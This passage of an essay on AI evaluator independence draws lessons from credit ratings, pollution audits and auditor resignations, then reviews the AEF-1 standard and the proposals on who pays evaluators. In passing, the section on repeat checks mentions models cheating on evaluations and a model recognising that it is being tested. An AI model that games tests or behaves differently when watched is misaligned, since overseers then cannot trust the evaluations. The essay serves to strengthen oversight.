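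The worst rating failures came before the financial crisis of 2008. The US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, alleging that its concern for market share and profits had led it to inflate ratings. S&P settled for $1.5 billion in 2015, according to *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, an essay that defends the issuer-pays model. The essay points out that companies issued very little new subprime mortgage debt after June 2007, so S&P had no new business to win by keeping its old ratings high. This is a fair objection to blaming fees for the slow downgrades that followed, but it doesn't explain why the original ratings were too high, when there was plenty of business to win.

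Jess Cornaggia told Treasury & Risk, in *Big Spenders Rank Higher* (2011), that inflated ratings were most common for the types of debt that earned the agencies most. The underlying study used data from Moody's, but Cornaggia expected the same pattern at S&P and Fitch because the three agencies' ratings tend to move together. An S&P spokesperson replied that nobody should extrapolate from one agency to another.

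Reputation probably works best when outsiders can discover mistakes quickly and blame the right organisation for them. A bond eventually defaults or gets repaid, and a second agency may have rated it differently in the meantime. AI evaluators get much less feedback of this kind. If an evaluator says a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and none follows, the evaluator may have been right or just careless and lucky.

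### What carries over to AI evaluation

Paying evaluators from a common fund would be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy, but an AI developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could still refuse to be evaluated. Gujarat's plants did not have that option because the law required them to have an audit.

An unfavorable finding can also cost the client money, no matter who pays the evaluator. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) examines a $900 billion market in loans whose interest rates depend on the borrower's credit rating, so a downgrade immediately makes the loan more expensive. Similarly, under AI developers' safety frameworks, a finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold can oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a release. Assigning evaluators at random would help, because the developer could not choose one less likely to find that the model had crossed the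 threshold.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified to do roughly the same job. AI evaluators are more specialised, and there might be only two or three that could test a particular model for biological risks. Choosing at random between even two would make it harder for a developer to get the more lenient one. But an evaluator that has never worked with a developer needs time to learn its systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has to learn a client's books. An assignment lasting several years would preserve that knowledge without letting the developer choose its evaluator.

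The repeat checks would be much harder to do for AI evaluations. An engineering college could return to the same chimney 10 days later and take the same measurement with standard equipment. To repeat a frontier evaluation, a second team needs the same version of the model, the same software and settings, enough computing power, and the developer's permission.

Two honest AI evaluators can also get very different results if they count cheating differently, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. If a fund paid evaluators a bonus for agreeing with a second team, as in Gujarat, it might penalise an evaluator for using a better method, or encourage both teams to report whatever they expected the other to find. The bonus made sense in Gujarat because everyone had to measure the same pollutants using the same standard methods.

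Checking part of an evaluation would be cheaper than checking all of it. A second evaluator could take a random 20% of the test records, rescore them without seeing the original scores, and rerun a few tasks. This would probably catch an evaluator that had ignored obvious cheating by the model or misreported a score. It would do little about a badly designed test, or about a model that recognised it was being tested both times.

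The Gujarat plants could also game their audits by switching on pollution controls for the day, because auditors scheduled their visits in advance. The repeat visits were unannounced, which made this harder. The nearest equivalent in AI is to test the public version of a model without telling the developer.

A competitor with different funding might be more practical than a full system of repeat checks. Egan-Jones seems to have made S&P more careful even though its own ratings were no better. A philanthropically funded evaluator could have the same effect on one paid by the developer if both tested the same model and could publish their findings. Li (2025), in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, found that companies also volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones was covering them. Developers might likewise include more of their unfavourable results in system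 cards if they expected somebody else to publish them. However, unlike Egan-Jones, which could rate companies uninvited, an AI evaluator needs the developer's invitation to test a model before release.

Honest reports would not necessarily make AI developers more careful either, since in Gujarat the plants that cut their pollution were mainly those at risk of severe penalties.

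## Company auditors who stayed, left or were replaced

An AI evaluator can drop a developer, or lose one as a client, without the public finding out. However, when an American public company parts with its auditor, it must disclose this within days and say who ended the relationship. Researchers have used thousands of these disclosures to study client exit and withdrawal, which for an auditor means resigning or declining to stand for reappointment. A company may dismiss an auditor for being too strict, and an auditor may resign because it no longer trusts the company.

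An auditor with doubts can also stay. Arthur Andersen stayed with Enron in 2001, while Ernst & Young (EY) left Super Micro in 2024.

### Arthur Andersen stays with Enron

Enron was an energy trading company that hid billions of dollars of debt in partnerships outside its own accounts. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of these partnerships and made money from them. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited Enron and worked for it as a consultant. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work. The Los Angeles Times (2002) put the total at $1 million a week.

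In early February 2001, a group of senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. According to Fox News (2015), Andersen accountant Michael Jones wrote in an email summary that the meeting had focused on Fastow's conflicts of interest and his earnings from one of the partnerships. The partners also discussed whether the size of Andersen's fees, which they expected to reach $100 million a year, could by itself make the firm look less independent. They decided that they could manage the risks, and Andersen stayed.

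Andersen later described the meeting as a standard annual review, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*. If so, Andersen had a regular procedure for considering withdrawal, and its partners used it to raise the right concerns ten months before Enron collapsed. Investors weren't told, because an auditor that decides to stay doesn't have to tell anyone it considered leaving.

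Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, denied that the fees had made the firm less vigilant. He said Enron accounted for "a fraction of 1 percent" of the fees at a $10 billion organisation, according to CFO magazine. That is correct, since $52 million is about half of 1% of $10 billion. But David Duncan, the partner who ran the Enron account, had far more to lose than Andersen as a whole. The Accenture staff who lead the evaluations may likewise depend on the contract with Anthropic much more than Accenture does.

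In August 2001, Enron employee Sherron Watkins also told Andersen about her serious concerns over the off-the-books deals. In October, Duncan objected when Enron planned to describe some of its losses as "non-recurring" in a press release. The Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Memo Cites Objections* reports that he recorded the objection in a memo for his files, and that an Andersen lawyer suggested he remove her own name from it. Enron published the release the next day and still called the losses non-recurring.

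Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. The Justice Department's *United States of America against David Duncan* (2002) charged Duncan with persuading others to obstruct justice in autumn 2001, in connection with the destruction of Enron documents. He pleaded guilty, but a court later let him withdraw the plea. A jury convicted Andersen, Enron's auditor, of obstruction in June 2002, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then it was too late to save the firm.

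Enron dismissed Andersen on 17 January 2002, according to CNN Money (2002), more than six weeks after the bankruptcy filing. The dismissal was not punishment for strict auditing, so a researcher who counted every dismissal that way would misclassify it.

### What the company and its auditor have to disclose

If Andersen had resigned in February 2001, Enron would have had to announce it. A company must report any change of auditor on Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular financial reports. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a law firm's guide, explains that the company has four business days and cannot wait for its annual report, even if the report is due that week. Item 4.01 of the form and Item 304 of the SEC's Regulation S-K require the company to disclose:

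- whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for reappointment or lost the job
- whether the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit, recommended or approved the change
- any unfavourable audit opinion in the last two years
- any serious disagreement over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit since the start of those two years, even if the two sides later settled it
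- certain "reportable events", such as the auditor telling the company that it can no longer rely on what management says

The company writes this account, so the rules give the auditor a chance to contradict it. The company must show the auditor the text, ask it to write to the SEC saying whether it agrees and, if not, where it disagrees, and then publish the letter. This is a useful check on a false account, but a departing auditor that wants to avoid trouble can write that it agrees.

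The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of public companies, also requires a prospective auditor to contact its predecessor before accepting the job. The new auditor must ask about management's integrity, disagreements, warnings the predecessor gave the audit committee, and why the company is changing auditors. The predecessor needs the company's permission to answer. If the company refuses, the new auditor must ask why and consider what the refusal means. This makes it harder for a company to hide a dispute from the new auditor, though an auditor that badly wants the client may accept the job anyway.

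Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act deals with illegal acts. It sets out a series of steps that can end with a report to the SEC:

1. An auditor that finds signs of an illegal act must work out whether one probably occurred and, if so, how it affects the accounts.
2. The auditor tells management and makes sure the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
3. Suppose the act has a material effect on the accounts and neither management nor the board deals with it properly. If the auditor expects this failure to lead to a non-standard audit report or a resignation, it must report its conclusions to the full board.
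4. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor must resign or send its own report to the SEC within another business day. An auditor that resigns still has to send the report.

An auditor that reaches the last step can't withdraw silently, and it has less reason to want to, because the law protects it from private lawsuits over what it says in the report. By contrast, under OpenAI's sample clauses for AI evaluators, an evaluator would apparently have needed permission to explain why it left.

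But the steps start when the auditor judges that something illegal probably happened. Congress passed Section 10A in 1995, so it already applied to Andersen when the partners discussed Enron's problems in February 2001. They talked about conflicts of interest and risky accounting, which are not necessarily illegal, so they could do so at length without triggering the law.

### EY resigns from Super Micro

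Super Micro makes computer servers. In 2020 it paid $17.5 million to settle an SEC investigation into its accounting, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Capital Brief. It hired EY as its auditor in March 2023.

In late July 2024, EY raised concerns about Super Micro's governance, transparency and internal controls against accounting errors and fraud. The board appointed a special committee to investigate. According to Moomoo, an investment platform that summarised the company's filing, the committee hired Cooley and a firm of forensic advisers. EY received more information during the review and began to question the company's commitment to integrity and whether the board was independent of management. EY resigned on 24 October during its first audit of the company, before issuing an audit report.

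Super Micro announced EY's resignation on 30 October, the last day the rules allowed. In a letter quoted in Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro*, EY said that new information had left it unable to rely on statements from management and the audit committee, and that it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management."

Much of this wording comes from the SEC's definition of a reportable event, which mentions only management. EY added the audit committee. An auditor that distrusts a company's managers would normally take its concerns to the audit committee, so EY was saying that it could not rely on the usual way of resolving them.

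EY did not say what the new information was. Super Micro disagreed with EY's decision to resign and said it did not expect to correct any of its past results. Bloomberg Tax's *Super Micro Says Auditor Ernst & Young Resigned Amid Review* (2024) notes that the special committee still lacked some of the relevant information then. According to the investment platform Longport, EY agreed with only parts of the company's filing. The shares fell 33% that day, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*.

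In November, Super Micro hired a new auditor, BDO. In December, the company announced that the special committee had found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board, and that the facts the committee had examined did not support EY's conclusions. The committee still recommended a new chief financial officer. Super Micro filed its overdue annual report on 25 February 2025. BDO concluded that the accounts were fairly presented but gave an adverse opinion on the company's internal controls.

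EY's resignation showed that it had lost confidence in the company's management and would rather give up the client than sign its accounts. This did not prove that the accounts were wrong, and BDO's favourable opinion on them is good evidence that they were right. But BDO's other opinion supports some of the concerns about internal controls that EY had raised in July.

EY's doubts about the managers' integrity are harder to settle. An audit opinion covers a company's accounts and controls, not the honesty of its managers. The special committee considered their conduct, but the board, whose independence EY had questioned, had appointed the committee. Because EY never published the information behind its doubts, outsiders can't tell whether it overreacted or had seen something that the committee judged differently.

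Leaving was also easier for EY than it would have been for Andersen. EY had not yet approved any of Super Micro's accounts, so it had no past opinion to defend. Andersen had approved Enron's for years, and resigning would have prompted people to ask why. An auditor may also resign mainly to avoid being sued later, rather than to protect the public, but investors can still learn something from the resignation.

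### How investors react

Super Micro's 33% share price fall was extreme. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk*, a 2018 study of these filings, describes an earlier analysis by Lynch (2008) of how much share prices moved on the day of an announcement, beyond what the wider market would predict. Lynch separated companies that named a new auditor in the same filing from those that announced only the departure and named a replacement days or weeks later.

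| What the company announced | Average unexpected change in share price |
|---|---|
| The auditor resigned, no replacement named | -2.86% |
| The auditor declined to stand again, no replacement named | -2.04% |
| The company dismissed the auditor, no replacement named | -1.06% |
| The auditor is leaving and a replacement is ready | No significant change |

Investors seem to see it as worse news when an auditor withdraws than when the company drops the auditor, at least if the company has no replacement ready. They also seem to care a lot about whether a replacement is ready. A company without one may not have expected the change, since a company that plans to switch for a lower fee or better service can line up the next auditor first.

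In the 2018 study, financial warning signs of manipulated accounts and bankruptcy were strongest when the auditor had resigned and the company had no replacement. This suggests that the combination is more informative than the word "resigned" alone. Resignations and dismissals may also be hard to tell apart. A company that expects its auditor to resign can dismiss it first, and an auditor that intends to resign can give the company time to find a successor and make the change look routine.

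Choi, Mande and Son (2019), in *How do investors react to auditor resignations?*, found that share prices start to fall 60 days before an auditor's resignation becomes public and keep falling for at least 30 days afterwards. Measuring only the announcement-day fall therefore misses much of the decline. But the early fall means that some of the bad news had other sources, so the resignation may not have caused the whole drop.

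Sancovschi examined 80 voluntary changes of auditor at 66 Brazilian companies between 2012 and 2019 and found that investors generally did not react. This conflicts only weakly with the studies that did find a reaction, because the main analysis grouped all the voluntary changes together, and Lynch also found no significant reaction to orderly replacements.

Griffin and Lont (2011), in *Audit fees around dismissals and resignations*, found unusually low audit fees before and after dismissals and unusually high fees around resignations. They think the low fees reflect auditors cutting their prices to keep the client. The high fees are probably because companies whose auditors resign take more work to audit. An auditor at risk of dismissal may therefore be charging less than usual when it most needs to resist the client. Resigning often means giving up a well-paid job.

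Auditor resignations are fairly common among small companies. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed companies that had changed auditors, and an estimated 22% said the auditor had resigned or declined to stand again. The figure was 29% for small companies and 4% for large ones, although the sample was small and the true figure for large companies could be as high as 16%. Frontier AI developers are the equivalent of very large clients, and if auditors rarely leave large clients, a resignation from one deserves more notice.

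### Whether strict auditors lose business

Since 2004, auditors of larger American companies have had to give an opinion on internal controls as well as on the accounts. The opinion on controls is adverse if the auditor finds a material weakness, which is a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility of a significant error getting through. An adverse opinion can lower the company's share price and raise its borrowing costs, but it also shows that the auditor did its job.

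Cowle and Rowe (2022), in *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, asked whether auditors lose business when they give adverse opinions. Earlier studies had found that companies often leave an auditor after receiving one. Cowle and Rowe looked instead at companies that had received a clean opinion but might have seen how the auditor treated others. They studied the local offices of audit firms because companies usually deal with a nearby office.

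An earlier version, a 2019 working paper by Cowle and Rowe, covers 4,996 yearly observations of audit offices between 2004 and 2016. Each additional adverse opinion was associated with client growth 2.2 percentage points lower over the next year, and fee growth 6.1 points lower. The average office had about 13 clients, so three or four adverse opinions corresponded to about one fewer client. Fees normally grew 5.4% a year, so the drop associated with one adverse opinion was larger than a typical year's growth.

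The effect was larger when the adverse opinion went to a bigger client, which other companies would be more likely to hear about. It weakened in the second year and disappeared by the third. The published version reached the same overall conclusion with somewhat different figures. Colorado State University's *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests* gives these as 2.8% lower client growth and 4.2% lower fees. The published version also found that an office could recover some of its lost growth by giving fewer adverse opinions.

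Cowle and Rowe left out companies that received an adverse opinion and then changed auditors, so direct retaliation can't explain the result. They also accounted for many other differences between offices, such as size, pending lawsuits and clients' finances. In the working paper, they found that offices that gave adverse opinions tended to end up with less risky clients. Risky companies may have avoided strict auditors, or the offices may have become more careful about which clients they accepted after finding serious problems, which is closer to withdrawal by the auditor. Cowle and Rowe favour the first explanation, partly because companies that left these offices tended to move to ones that gave fewer adverse opinions.

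Accounting firms also seem to penalize individual partners who issue adverse opinions. *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?* (Bakke, Cowle and colleagues, 2025) found that these partners were significantly more likely to lose clients to a colleague the next year, and tended to end up with lower-paying and less prestigious work. The effects appear stronger when the client matters more to the firm's income, according to *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* (Bakke and Rowe, 2026). In New York's garages, by contrast, the pressure to please customers seemed to affect the business more than the individual inspector. An AI evaluator's rules about funding would not stop its managers from reassigning a researcher whose findings had annoyed a developer.

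Auditors can lose clients without giving an adverse opinion. Colorado State University's *Companies that miss earnings expectations are more likely to fire their auditors* (2023) describes Eric Lohwasser's finding that companies were more likely to fire their auditors when profits fell just short of analysts' forecasts. A more lenient auditor might have let the company adjust its figures enough to meet the forecast.

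Companies also dismiss auditors for doing bad work. *Determinants and Market Consequences of Auditor Dismissals after Accounting Restatements* (Hennes, Leone and Miller, 2014) examines dismissals that followed a restatement, which is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. A board that fires an auditor for missing an error is doing what investors would want. A dismissal is therefore evidence of pressure on the auditor only if something else, such as its timing or an adverse opinion, suggests that the auditor was being strict.

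### Opinion shopping

Early US studies of companies that changed auditors compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. They found no general improvement and concluded that opinion shopping, or replacing a strict auditor in the hope of a more favorable opinion, was futile.

Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, argued against judging the effect of switching auditors by comparing the opinions a company received before and after. Suppose a company received a clean opinion last year but is now in financial trouble. Its current auditor has a 70% chance of giving an unfavourable opinion, and a new auditor has a 50% chance. If the company switches and still receives an unfavourable opinion, comparing the two opinions suggests that switching made things worse, though it reduced the risk of an unfavourable opinion by 20 percentage points.

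To avoid this mistake, Lennox also studied companies that kept their auditors. The data covered 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor and 828 dismissals between 1996 and 1998, and left out resignations, because a company that loses its auditor involuntarily isn't shopping. Lennox used each company's finances and previous opinion to estimate two probabilities:

- the chance of an unfavourable opinion if the company kept its auditor
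- the chance of an unfavourable opinion if it hired a new one

If companies shop for opinions, they should be more likely to dismiss their auditor when keeping it carries a higher risk of an unfavorable opinion than replacing it. Lennox found this pattern and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the 828 dismissals, or about 140. These dismissals tended to happen later in the year than others. Waiting gives a company a better idea of what its current auditor will say and leaves the next auditor less time to find problems.

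Lennox identified these cases only through a statistical model, so the 17% figure depends on how well the model predicted opinions that auditors never gave. Even if that figure is right, companies made most dismissals for other reasons.

Audit committees were more likely to disapprove of auditor dismissals that looked like opinion shopping. But when a committee disapproved, its independent members were also more likely to leave. Lennox could not tell whether managers pushed them out or they resigned in protest. Either way, the company lost some of the directors most likely to object the next time.

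Lennox's data come from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron. The Act made audit committees responsible for choosing auditors, but Cowle and Rowe cite later studies that found companies still shopping for better opinions on their internal controls.

Other findings are mixed. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) applied Lennox's method to many years of Spanish data and found that companies successfully shopped for opinions by changing audit firms. It found no evidence that they did so by switching partners within the same firm, though an earlier study had found that companies in China did. The 2018 study of American filings also cites research that found no average increase in earnings manipulation after companies changed auditors.

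New auditors may uncover old mistakes. PCAOB's *Data Points* reports that from 2005 to 2024, an average of 29% of companies with a "Big R" restatement, the kind that corrects a serious error, had changed auditors in the year before, compared with 11% of companies in general. Some of these companies may have dismissed an auditor that was about to find the error, and the next auditor found it anyway. In other cases, the old auditor may have missed the error for years. Periodically assigning AI models to a new evaluator could have the same benefit.

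### How often the stated reasons are uninformative

A company that has just switched auditors to get a more favorable opinion is unlikely to say so. Roddel (2021), in *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*, describes a study by Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Sustersic Stevens of about 1,400 auditor firings. They found that disclosures of a disagreement or another auditor concern had no systematic value in predicting whether a company would later restate its accounts. Burks thought this was because companies disclosed such concerns rarely and inconsistently, even though the law required it.

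According to CFO, an earlier version of the study that used a large sample of 3,976 dismissals from 2001 to 2012 also found that the disclosures had "little incremental predictive power".

When a company fired its auditor was more informative. Companies usually hire their auditor early in the financial year, so one that fires it in the second half has changed its mind within months. Burks and Stevens found that firings in the third or fourth quarter, or while the auditor was checking the year's accounts, raised the chance of a future restatement by roughly 40%. If 10 in 100 companies would normally restate, about 14 in 100 would after a late firing. Yet companies that fired their auditors late were no more likely to disclose a dispute.

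*Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* found a similar pattern among companies that switched auditors while an audit was under way. These companies restated their accounts more often, were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive, and had worse share returns. Yet their filings did not disclose more adverse events than those of other companies that switched auditors.

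A company's stated reason for changing auditors may reveal little, even if it is true. In the GAO survey, an estimated 40% of companies that had changed auditors, and 67% of the large ones, said they wanted a better working relationship. This could mean that the old auditor didn't return calls, or that it kept refusing to approve the accounts.

Auditors, too, often say little about why they left. The 2018 study cites research on British companies that found very few auditors mentioned any problem in their resignation letters. EY's letter to Super Micro was unusual because it gave a serious reason, though it left out the facts behind it.

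Some evidence suggests that the disclosures can be useful. Choi and colleagues found that investors reacted negatively when companies reported specific problems alongside an auditor's resignation. This is compatible with the results of Burks and Stevens, who studied firings. A resigning auditor may be more willing to put a problem on record, and a disclosed problem can matter to investors even if most companies with problems disclose nothing.

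Burks and Stevens doubted that another disclosure rule would help, since the SEC had already changed the rules several times. They suggested that regulators ask companies directly why they had fired their auditors. The SEC did this at least once, in 2010, when it wrote to Blue Wave Group. The company replied that its auditor had misrepresented its expertise, had been difficult to work with, and had assigned it a main contact who was still a student. The reply gave only the company's side, but investors had far more to judge than in the usual filing.

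## Independence rules for AI evaluators

An AI developer can usually replace an evaluator without telling anyone, whereas an American public company that replaces its auditor must report the change within four business days. Evaluators, researchers and legislators have proposed rules to make AI evaluators more independent. The rules differ in who chooses the evaluator, who pays, what the public learns and what happens if the work ends early. The evaluators' own standard deals mostly with disclosure and working conditions, while the new American laws deal mostly with who is qualified to evaluate.

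### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. NPR reports that Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, chairs the Forum. Evaluators therefore wrote the standard for judging their own independence. They knew from experience what developers withhold, but they also had a reason to leave out conditions they could not meet.

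*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions on access, resources and methods. Bak-Coleman, the Forum's most detailed critic, quotes those on control and conflicts of interest.

| Subject | What AEF-1 asks for |
|---|---|
| Control | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator |
| Access | The evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally examine its internals |
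| Resources | The evaluator has enough time, and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests |
| Methods and results | The evaluator decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results |
| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator |

The condition on control would clearly rule out an evaluator that the developer owns. A fee is harder to classify. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year. If $500,000 comes from one developer, the evaluator could lose the contract and stay in business. If $6 million comes from that developer, the developer could put the evaluator out of business by not renewing, even if it had never given the evaluator an instruction. An accountant would call the larger amount material, meaning big enough to affect a reasonable person's judgement.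 A rule on payment therefore needs to consider how much of the evaluator's income comes from one developer, as well as whether the fee depends on the result.

AEF-1 also applies to only one evaluation at a time. An evaluator fills in a checklist, which shows readers which conditions the evaluation met. But if a developer refuses all access, there is no evaluation and no checklist. And if a developer drops an evaluator after a harsh report, the checklists for that report and for the next evaluator's report could both show every condition as met.

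Adan and colleagues make the related criticism that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing. They argue that the first question is whether an evaluator can get and keep adequate access on its own terms. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and the joint tests run by an international network of government institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran the models. It might therefore have been unable to repeat the evaluation, despite contributing a good deal to it.

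In the African projects, researchers who designed an evaluation but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access behind it never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from Adan and colleagues' definition of independence, which includes the ability to keep evaluating over time. Their classification of resources is still useful. They count a philanthropic grant as controlled by the evaluator, because no provider can withdraw it during the funded period, but they count free credits from a company as only partly controlled. By the same reasoning, METR controls its donations but not its access to unreleased models.

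### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman's first criticism concerned the Forum's members. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, November 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators, while staff move between all three. Page Hedley, for example, worked as a policy adviser at OpenAI and then at a philanthropic organisation before co-founding Guidelight, one of the Forum's members. Bak-Coleman asked whether the public would trust environmental inspectors with the same kind of links to oil companies.

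People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In December he argued in a second post that the standard is full of loopholes. The standard is about 19 pages long, but he found that it doesn't draw on the large body of research about conflicts of interest in other fields.

The AEF-1 checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or has an offer to start next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

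He gives three examples:

- One member of the team behind METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
- A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card.
- A researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not show his recent employment.

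METR's answer in the first example was accurate, since talks about a job don't count as a job. Readers who looked beyond the checklist could learn of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which are Bak-Coleman's source. But another evaluator could answer "No" to the same question and not disclose such talks anywhere. AEF-1's general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers job talks, but an evaluator has to recognise the conflict without being asked about it.

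The objection about former employees is also sound, but it would be a poor reason to ban them. They know how a developer's systems work and where problems might be hidden, and evaluators already have trouble hiring people with that knowledge. Some may still own shares in the company, because former employees usually have to wait before they can sell. A question about the last four years would take an evaluator very little effort to answer and would help readers decide how much a past job matters.

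AEF-1's condition on control mentions only the developer whose system is under evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore each control an evaluator that tests the other without breaking that condition. An evaluator controlled by a rival might be too harsh. If two companies controlled each other's evaluators, they might find it convenient to be lenient.

Bak-Coleman's example of this loophole is Anthropic's 2025 investment in Goodfire, which now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, so the loophole concerns control rather than secrecy. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. AI evaluators could similarly let a person with such a tie explain the technical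 evidence but not decide the conclusion.

Bak-Coleman combines conflicts of interest involving family, donors and future access in an invented story about a brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to found an evaluator, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He also worries that he won't be invited back if his report is critical, so he writes a favourable one and takes the job. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

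An honest evaluator in the brother's position would still have to disclose a great deal, because the general requirement covers any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, and almost anyone would consider his sister's shares relevant. The checklist matters more for conflicts that are easier to excuse, such as a close friend at the company. Specific questions also make it harder to omit a conflict and later claim it seemed unimportant.

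The objection about donors is right that an evaluator looks less independent if a donor owns shares in a developer, and readers would want to know about those shares even if a charity passes the money on. It is harder to predict which way such a donor would push an evaluator. Someone with a large investment in a developer might prefer reassuring reports, but many of these donors fund safety work because they think AI is dangerous, and they might be disappointed by a report that finds little risk. Bak-Coleman's map shows that the links exist, but not that they changed any finding. He used AI extensively to draw it and asks readers to report mistakes, so any particular link is worth checking before relying on it.

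Disclosure can do little about the conflict of interest created by an evaluator's hope of future access. Every evaluator that wants to test a developer's next model has this conflict, so they would all give the same answer on a disclosure checklist. A remedy would have to limit the developer's ability to withhold access, for example by guaranteeing access to several models in advance.

Bak-Coleman quotes a better general test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published those details. This resembles the American test for whether an auditor appears independent. It also helps with the problem that outsiders don't know the relevant facts, because staff have to imagine an outsider who does. But METR applies the test to itself, and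 people tend to be generous when they imagine how others would see them.

### The Forum's open letter

On 18 September 2026, the Forum published a letter on embedded evaluators that goes further than AEF-1 in several ways. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) makes five demands:

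1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, with full editorial control. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies may redact material only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as privacy, security or critical interests in intellectual property.
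4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after such a finding.
5. Evaluators should have the access of a highly privileged employee, including private conversations with relevant staff, except where sensitive data belongs to customers or other outsiders.

The letter lets the developer choose its evaluators. It calls for several, so a developer that picks one lenient organisation still has to deal with reports from the others. This fails if the developer picks lenient organisations for every risk, and the letter's only limit on the choice is that evaluators need relevant expertise.

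It also allows the developer to pay the evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The ban on other significant business with the developer is more demanding, because an evaluator can lose consulting work over a report even if its fee is safe.

Some of the signatories would benefit from these rules, including the heads of Transluce, Vals AI and FAR.AI, and staff from METR and SecureBio. Nonprofits could meet the condition on other business far more easily than a large consulting firm, so the rules would also protect nonprofits from some of their best-funded competitors. That doesn't make the condition wrong, and many signatories, including the university professors, have no obvious stake in which evaluators win the work.

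The fourth demand comes closest to dealing with an engagement that ends early. If an evaluator's funding continues, a developer can't punish the evaluator financially by ending the contract. But under the letter's demands, neither side would have to announce that the work has stopped. A developer could end an evaluation a week before it was due to finish, and the public might never hear about it, even if the evaluator stayed fully funded. A short public notice from both sides would fill this gap.

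Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published four weeks later, adopts part of the Forum's position. Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, which the post lists as an evaluator, could pass this test because of its size but still fail the Forum's test on other significant business.

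### Paying into a common fund

In 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie argued in Tech Policy Press that small evaluators can't stay objective if they depend on the companies they assess. They say this can happen without fraud, such as when an evaluator comes to rely on regular contracts from one company, owns shares in it, receives a bonus linked to its performance or later accepts a job there. They propose a common fund that frontier companies would pay into.

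Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to build something like TÜV, the German inspection organisation, before a disaster forces them to. TÜV began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into a system that now certifies vehicles and medical devices.

A brewer whose boiler exploded lost a building and perhaps a worker, so the association's members had good reason to want honest inspections. The association also sold insurance, so it presumably had to pay when its inspectors missed a dangerous boiler. By contrast, if an AI model helps someone cause a disaster, most of the victims will be people outside the company. Paying evaluators from a common fund would remove a reason to be lenient, but they would not automatically lose anything by missing the danger.

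To see what the fund would change, suppose that five developers each contribute $10 million a year, and that an administrator pays an evaluator $4 million to test one developer's model. If the report is harsh, the developer can't withhold the $4 million. But what happens next depends on the rest of the rules:

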